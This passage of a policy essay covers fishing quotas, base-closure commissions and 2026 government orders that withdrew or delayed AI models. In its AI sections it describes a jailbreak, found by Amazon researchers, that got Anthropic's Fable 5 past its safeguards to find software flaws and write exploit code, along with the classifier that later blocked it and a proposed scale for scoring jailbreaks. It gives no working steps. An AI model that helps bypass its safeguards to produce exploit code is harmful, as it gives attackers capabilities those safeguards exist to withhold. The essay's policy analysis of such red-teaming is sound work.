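Fisheries managers can also compensate people at little cost to the treasury through individual transferable quotas, under which each fisher owns a share of the total allowable catch and can sell that share. A similar system for Canada's offshore companies became permanent in 1988. The Auditor General of Canada noted that the companies then greatly reduced their fleets without a buyback. Under such a system, a company can save money by catching its share with fewer boats.

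Suppose a fisher owns 1% of an annual catch of 1,000 tonnes and earns $1,000 a tonne, or $10,000 a year. At 10% interest, the share is worth $100,000. Scientists propose cutting the catch to 700 tonnes for five years, after which it could rise to 1,500 tonnes permanently. The fisher's income would fall to $7,000 and then rise to $15,000, and the share would be worth about $120,000 today. Even someone about to retire would gain from the cut, by selling the share at the higher price. This gain depends on the interest rate, as Clark's result suggests. At 25%, the cut would make the share worth slightly less.

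*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted tradable quotas by the end. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its highest recorded catch. By that definition, about 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, but the rate in fisheries with tradable quotas was about half that in the others.

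Governments might have chosen healthier fisheries for the new system, so Costello and colleagues also compared each one with similar fisheries that were in the same region or caught related species. The gap was still about seven percentage points. Each additional year under the quotas lowered the chance of collapse by about half a percentage point, enough to offset the rising trend in other fisheries.

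Later researchers questioned whether the shares themselves caused the improvement. Nowlis and van Benthem (2012), in *Do Property Rights Lead to Sustainable Catch Increases?*, pointed out that the comparison group included fisheries with no catch limit, so fisheries that introduced a limit and divided it into shares may have benefited mainly from the limit. They also suspected that better record-keeping, which often accompanies quotas, explained much of the later rise in reported catches. Better records would also make collapse look rarer, since the 2008 study measured collapse by catch.

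Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) separated the effect of a catch limit from the effect of dividing it into shares. Boats were over-exploiting 41% of stocks where managers controlled only fishing effort, such as days at sea. The figure was 13% where the whole fleet had a catch limit and 9% where fishers held shares of the limit. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the limit. The researchers found no evidence that either fleet-wide limits or shares increased the amount of fish in the sea.

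Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, objected that causation could be reversed, because a government may introduce shares when a fishery is doing well and has profits to divide, or when it is in crisis. They found that fisheries that later got shares had already been developing differently from the rest. To deal with this, they used a country's adoption of quotas for things like water, hunting and pollution to predict whether it would adopt them for fish. This method assumes that countries with those other quotas don't also manage fish better in other ways, which is hard to prove.

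They still found that individual quotas reduced the chance of collapse by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, and by more when fishers could trade them. But when they used direct estimates of fish stocks for a smaller group of fisheries, the result was too uncertain to confirm the effect. The benefit also took about a decade to appear, so a fisher who will retire in five years has to trust that quota buyers will pay for it in advance.

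### Who ends up owning the fish

Trading tends to concentrate fishing quotas among fewer owners, as the most efficient buy out the others. A village whose fishers sell may lose its boats for good. The sellers are paid, but their crews and the local processing plant usually get nothing. *Long-term effects of group rights to fisheries* (Berman, 2024) notes that individual tradable rights have created wealth and promoted conservation but also reduced employment and increased inequality in fishing communities.

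Isaksen and Richter mention that a few large owners may find it easier to cooperate. They also cite the worry that fishers who rent quota from absentee owners will care less about the stock. A crew that rents for one season has no claim on later catches, so it gains nothing from a cut in today's catch.

Governments can limit the concentration of quota ownership. *Are fishery management upgrades worth the cost?* suggests ownership caps or cooperatives. Alaska gave some fishing rights to six non-profit organisations representing 65 small, largely Indigenous communities. Norway tightly restricts quota sales in its coastal fisheries, yet Liu, Pincinato and colleagues (2024) found that individual quotas raised productivity and the prices of some fish there. Restrictions may therefore reduce the economic gains from quotas less than economists expected, but owners have less to gain from a long recovery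 if their shares are harder to sell.

Shares of this kind suit fisheries because fish stocks can grow back and allow larger catches later. They offer nothing to the maker of a withdrawn drug, which has no such future gain to wait for.

### The base-closure commissions

Every member of the US Congress can support closing surplus military bases in general and still fight to keep the one at home open. If members vote on each base separately, they can save every base by trading votes. A 1977 law gave members more ways to delay closures, and the Pentagon closed hardly any major bases in the following decade.

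In 1988 Congress handed the choice to an independent commission, and in 1990 it settled on this procedure for later rounds:

1. The Pentagon proposes a list of closures, using published criteria.
2. The commission holds hearings, visits bases and changes the list where it disagrees.
3. The president accepts the whole list or sends it back.
4. The closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against the whole list within 45 days.

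If a list contains 30 bases in 30 districts, only 30 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives have a strong reason to oppose it. Those 30 can vote against it and tell their voters they did everything they could. The closures go ahead unless Congress blocks them, and it never blocked a list in the five rounds of 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against a resolution to stop the closures.

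The commissioners' independence made the lists easier to accept. In 2005 they took the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, off the Pentagon's closure list, which showed that a good case could save a base. Towns that lost a base also got federal planning grants and often the base's land, so the government combined bundling with some compensation.

Congress has been much less willing to start new rounds. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the list but tried to keep jobs at two large bases in California and Texas by bringing in private contractors. Republicans accused him of protecting his votes in the next election, and Congress allowed no further round until 2005. The 2005 round cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $21 billion, and GAO found that the projected savings over 20 years had shrunk from about $36 billion to $10 billion. The Pentagon asked for another round every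 year from 2012 to 2017, estimating that about a fifth of its capacity was surplus, and Congress refused each time. Members doubted the savings and worried about closing bases the country might need later. They also knew from experience that once a commission existed, they probably could not save a base on its list.

A safety regulator usually faces one dangerous product at a time and cannot wait until it has 30. A company also has a right to have its product judged on its own evidence, and should not lose a sound drug because the other 29 on a list are bad. Bundling fits better when an agency reviews a backlog, as the FDA did before it removed hundreds of ineffective drugs in the 1970s, or sets many limits together. Even then, the ban on changing the list matters. European ministers settle dozens of fishing quotas at one meeting each December, but they can bargain over each one, so a minister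 can still win a bigger quota for a particular port.

The default rule would be easier to borrow for a single product. Suppose an independent panel could recommend withdrawing a drug, and the withdrawal took effect after 60 days unless the agency head rejected it in writing. An agency head who wanted to avoid blame could let the deadline pass and point to the panel. The drug's maker would need a quick appeal, because the agency head would have little reason to overrule a mistaken recommendation.

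## Government orders to withhold or withdraw AI models

In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took two of the most capable AI models off the market with a letter, whereas the US Congress had needed an independent commission to close surplus military bases. Lutnick offered no compensation and had published no test that the models had failed. Officials were clearly willing to impose a loss, but nobody outside the government knew what would lead them to do so.

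### The voluntary framework of 2 June

The models came from Anthropic, an American AI company. In April it had announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, an ability that helps defenders repair the flaws and attackers exploit them. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI".

President Trump chose something weaker. His order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up this process:

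1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, uses a classified process to measure how well a model can attack computers.
2. If the model is capable enough, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

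Each developer decides whether to take part. The order bars using this process to create a mandatory licence for releasing a model and gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that Trump cited no particular statute, did not define a trusted partner, and set no deadline for giving the public a model after the partners received it.

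### Ninety minutes on a Friday

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for use in defence.

Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

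Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company understood that the concern was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

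### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had used similar letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to stop people using an AI model.

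A person who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

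The government could reply that access to a model can give away the technology, because a rival can ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing access to a model with access to ordinary software. Programmers write software as source code, and computers run a translated version, from which a determined engineer can sometimes work out the original. Even so, the export rules do not treat showing the translated version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

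In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) took a more favorable view of the government's legal authority, calling it plausible. Working attack code, for example, might count as controlled technology even if an AI model wrote it. But that would justify controlling only some of the models' answers, and Lutnick had restricted all use of the models by foreigners, including ordinary uses such as a Canadian getting help with a spreadsheet.

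No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. Such a case would have been hard to win because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

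### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests, so some of the loss continued after the order ended.

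In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that he neither defined a breach nor promised notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm's client had lost access to Fable, but two Republican and two Democratic members of the House had already asked for much the same things. They wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had used and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

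The owner of a grounded MD-11 at least knew that the aircraft needed an approved inspection, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate its conditions.

### Danger, arbitrary power or punishment

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, defended the order as a reluctant last resort. He said a trusted partner had shown that a jailbreak could turn Fable into something like a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says it learned of one narrow technique that exposed minor flaws. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

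Withdrawing a product prevents only the harm that its substitutes could not also cause. If Fable could help with 100 kinds of attack, and models still on sale could help with 95 of them, withdrawing Fable would prevent at most the other five. On the public evidence, the order looks like a wrongful loss.

But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. It says the Commerce Department's own testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong, but that does not show what else the government knew. Officials also had to decide within days, and one small bypass can be the first sign of a larger one. Anthropic itself thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards against many kinds of attack.

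One official gave Axios a different reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). That could justify a short delay even if the jailbreak was trivial. But it would apply equally to any other model with the same abilities, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others this way.

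Transformer called the order the worst version of a licensing system, although it thinks dangerous models probably need government oversight. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). He insisted that it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He also said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an opaque, "almost vibes-based system".

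Other critics suspect that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The company had been fighting the Department of Defense since February over the military's use of its models, and the department was trying in court to label it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of his building. Some facts are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Amazon, whose report set off the order, had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and it also asked one of Anthropic's main rivals to hold back a model.

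All three readings could be partly true. An official may sincerely fear a cyberattack, have no rules to follow, and feel little reluctance because colleagues already dislike the company that will bear the loss. In the blame model, b is small when that company has few allies in the government, so the official acts sooner. The June order is therefore poor evidence of how the same officials would treat a company they liked.

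### What the order cost

Neither the government nor Anthropic has published a figure for the loss. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered the pessimistic end of its range for Anthropic's stock market value to about $627 billion because of the order, then raised it towards $720 billion once the order ended. Its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Anthropic had not yet listed its shares, so the $93 billion difference is a change in one forecaster's estimate, not a measured loss.

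Customers had no warning. They had to find every tool that relied on Fable and switch it to something else, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised. Most could, because Anthropic's older models stayed available, which probably softened the protests. People defending computer networks had a stronger complaint. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argued that the order hurt defenders although it was meant to stop attackers.

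The order lasted less than three weeks, but its larger cost may come later, if foreign customers move to non-American models and American companies lose sales for years. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Nobody can yet say how many customers will move, and some already had reasons to avoid depending on American suppliers.

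### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished rules

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had planned to release its model GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The government asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with officials, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the request had delayed the full release by about 12 days.

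Officials gave OpenAI no order it could challenge. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the company could hardly refuse two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Kessler came close to confirming this when he told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the June framework. The think tank often criticizes the president, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

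This looks more like the opposite of forbearance, because officials got results from a power that had no written conditions. The effect on companies may resemble that of the FDA's informal requests to withdraw a drug, but a drug maker can look up the grounds for a withdrawal order.

Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models it covers. There is a case for keeping the tests secret, since an attacker could learn from them what to try and a developer could train a model to pass. Neither risk explains why the government should hide who makes the decision, how long it may take, and how a company can contest it.

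### An accord and its auditors

On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

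The auditors will be in place a month before they have a common standard to audit against, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. This delay matters little if the standards turn out to be clear. A bigger worry is that each company will choose its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, much as Boeing's employees had when they checked Boeing's designs for the FAA. As far as is known, the companies have lost little so far, since hiring an auditor takes nothing off the market. The accord will test the willingness to impose losses only if an auditor finds something serious just before a profitable launch.

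### A request to stop studying codes

In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptographic methods and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

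In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The NSA had made a request, not an order, so there was no appeal route, and no legal basis for the request was reported.

A pause could give banks and software companies time to replace weak methods before attackers learn of them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If a foreign team finds the same weakness six months later, the pause will have deprived defenders of six months of preparation. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, and can gain from a weakness that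 stays secret. Outsiders cannot tell which of these two jobs prompted the request.

### The European Commission's power to order a recall

The European Union set out its powers in law, in the AI Act, before using them. The Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after providers' duties took effect for new models, so by early December it had held that power for only four months.

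The Commission's AI Office usually begins by evaluating the model, perhaps after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can then hold talks with the company and accept binding promises instead of issuing an order. If it plans a formal measure, it normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond, but it can shorten this in an emergency. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

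The criteria are looser than this procedure suggests. Before the Commission can demand that a company reduce a risk, its evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about danger across the EU. A withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate under the act. The Commission would have to give reasons and defend them in court, which Lutnick never did, but no company can calculate in advance what would trigger an order. The AI Office also has a mild promotional mandate, since part of its job is to support European AI.

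### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority imposed a loss on an AI company three years before Lutnick did. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said the company had no proper legal basis for training on people's data, did not tell them it was doing so, and did not check whether users were children. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within days.

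The authority enforces privacy law and has no duty to help the AI industry. It is also independent of the government, in which Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, criticised the order as excessive. In April the authority published a list of changes that OpenAI had to make. The company made enough of them to return on 28 April, and it could have challenged the order in an Italian court in the meantime.

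The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured some of the loss by tracking more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time, so part of the recovery may have come from people evading the order. The loss was probably small for most users, but it could be larger today because many more businesses depend on such models.

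The Italian case also shows a risk of separating safety regulation from industry promotion. An agency with a single mission acts on the harm in its statute, in this case misuse of personal data. The Italian agency had no authority over cyberattacks or biological weapons, and its order would have done little to protect people from them.

### Four questions for each system

| System | Is safety separate from promotion? | Is there a binding limit? | Who has to prove what? | Who can review a decision? |
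|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | No, the order has both aims | A threshold set by a classified process, with no required action | Nobody, since companies can stay out | Nobody |
| Export controls on Anthropic | No, the Commerce Department also promotes American business | None published | Officials relied on their own finding, then Anthropic had to satisfy them | Courts, on narrow grounds |
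| White House accord | No, the White House runs both | Standards due in January 2027 | Companies, to auditors they hire | No public route |
| EU AI Act | No, the AI Office has both jobs | None that forces a withdrawal | Companies must assess serious risks, and the Commission must justify an order | EU courts |
| Italian data protection order | Yes | None | OpenAI had to meet a published list | Italian courts |

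None of these systems has a trigger like the capital rule for banks, so officials can wait as long as they like when the company is popular. A trigger would need a reliable measurement, which is harder to find for AI than for a bank's capital or a stock of fish. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to turn into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The companies drafting the scale have an interest in high thresholds, but a government could adopt the four criteria and set its own thresholds.

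*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) points out that the government also lacks any remedy between closed-door pressure and an emergency order. Under a graduated system, it could have ordered Anthropic to block all cybersecurity requests for the roughly two weeks the new classifier took, while leaving Fable available for everything else. Sacks would answer that officials had asked for a fix and been refused, but a request is easier to refuse than an order with a deadline.

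### How well the drug model fits

The "FDA for AI" that officials mentioned would make its decision before a model's release. The company would have to show that its model was safe enough, and a refusal would not take away something customers already relied on. Leading AI companies release new models often, so they would have the same reason as established drug companies to keep the regulator's good opinion.

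Carpenter and Ezell's 2024 paper examined drug-style approval for AI models and found several problems with applying it. The first is defining the product. A tablet stays the same after its trials, but a developer can change a model's safeguards in two weeks, as Anthropic did, and other companies can build the model into products its developer never tested. If every change needed a new year-long approval and a new generation of models appeared every three months, the public would always be using models about four generations old. Without new approvals, though, the original tests would soon be a poor guide to the model in use.

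An AI model's dangers are also harder to list and measure than a drug's. Drug trials test for side effects in patients who are not trying to cause any, whereas attackers search for a model's weaknesses. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, testers who make 5,000 attempts have about a 40% chance of finding a way through. If the public makes a million attempts, someone will almost certainly find one and can post it online for everybody else. Carpenter and Ezell call such risks transmissible, and drug trials are not designed for them.

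Evaluations before release are still useful because they can rule out the worst models and show which safeguards are weak. But a pass would be weaker evidence of safety than a successful drug trial, so the regulator would also need the power to suspend a model quickly. Suspension works for a model that runs on the company's own servers. Anthropic switched Fable off within hours in June 2026 and switched it back on a day after the controls ended, which is faster than any drug withdrawal or aircraft grounding.

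### Weights that nobody can recall

Some companies publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Researchers and small firms can then study and adapt a model without permission, and nobody can switch it off. Khawam (2026) emphasises in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer cannot recall the copies either, though he thinks export controls can still work at other points.

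If evidence of a serious danger appears three months after release, a company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, so the danger lasts three months. If the weights are public and the copies stay useful for five years, the danger lasts 20 times as long. A regulator should therefore want much stronger evidence of safety before a company publishes the weights than before it offers the same model online. Approval in advance fits AI best when the weights will be public, because suspending the model afterwards does so little.

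Export rules generally exempt published software, so a company that publishes its model's weights may be harder to control than one that keeps them on its servers. An American approval rule would also not stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model, which limits the safety gained from blocking an American one.

A new approval law would face constitutional problems too. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so an agency would probably need explicit authority from Congress. It is also uncertain whether model weights count as speech protected by the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle,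 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

Those protections could put the burden of proof on the government, whereas in drug approval the manufacturer bears it. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a body that licenses speech must decide quickly and must prove in court that a film may be banned. If judges treated model weights like films, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous before its release, when there is the least evidence.
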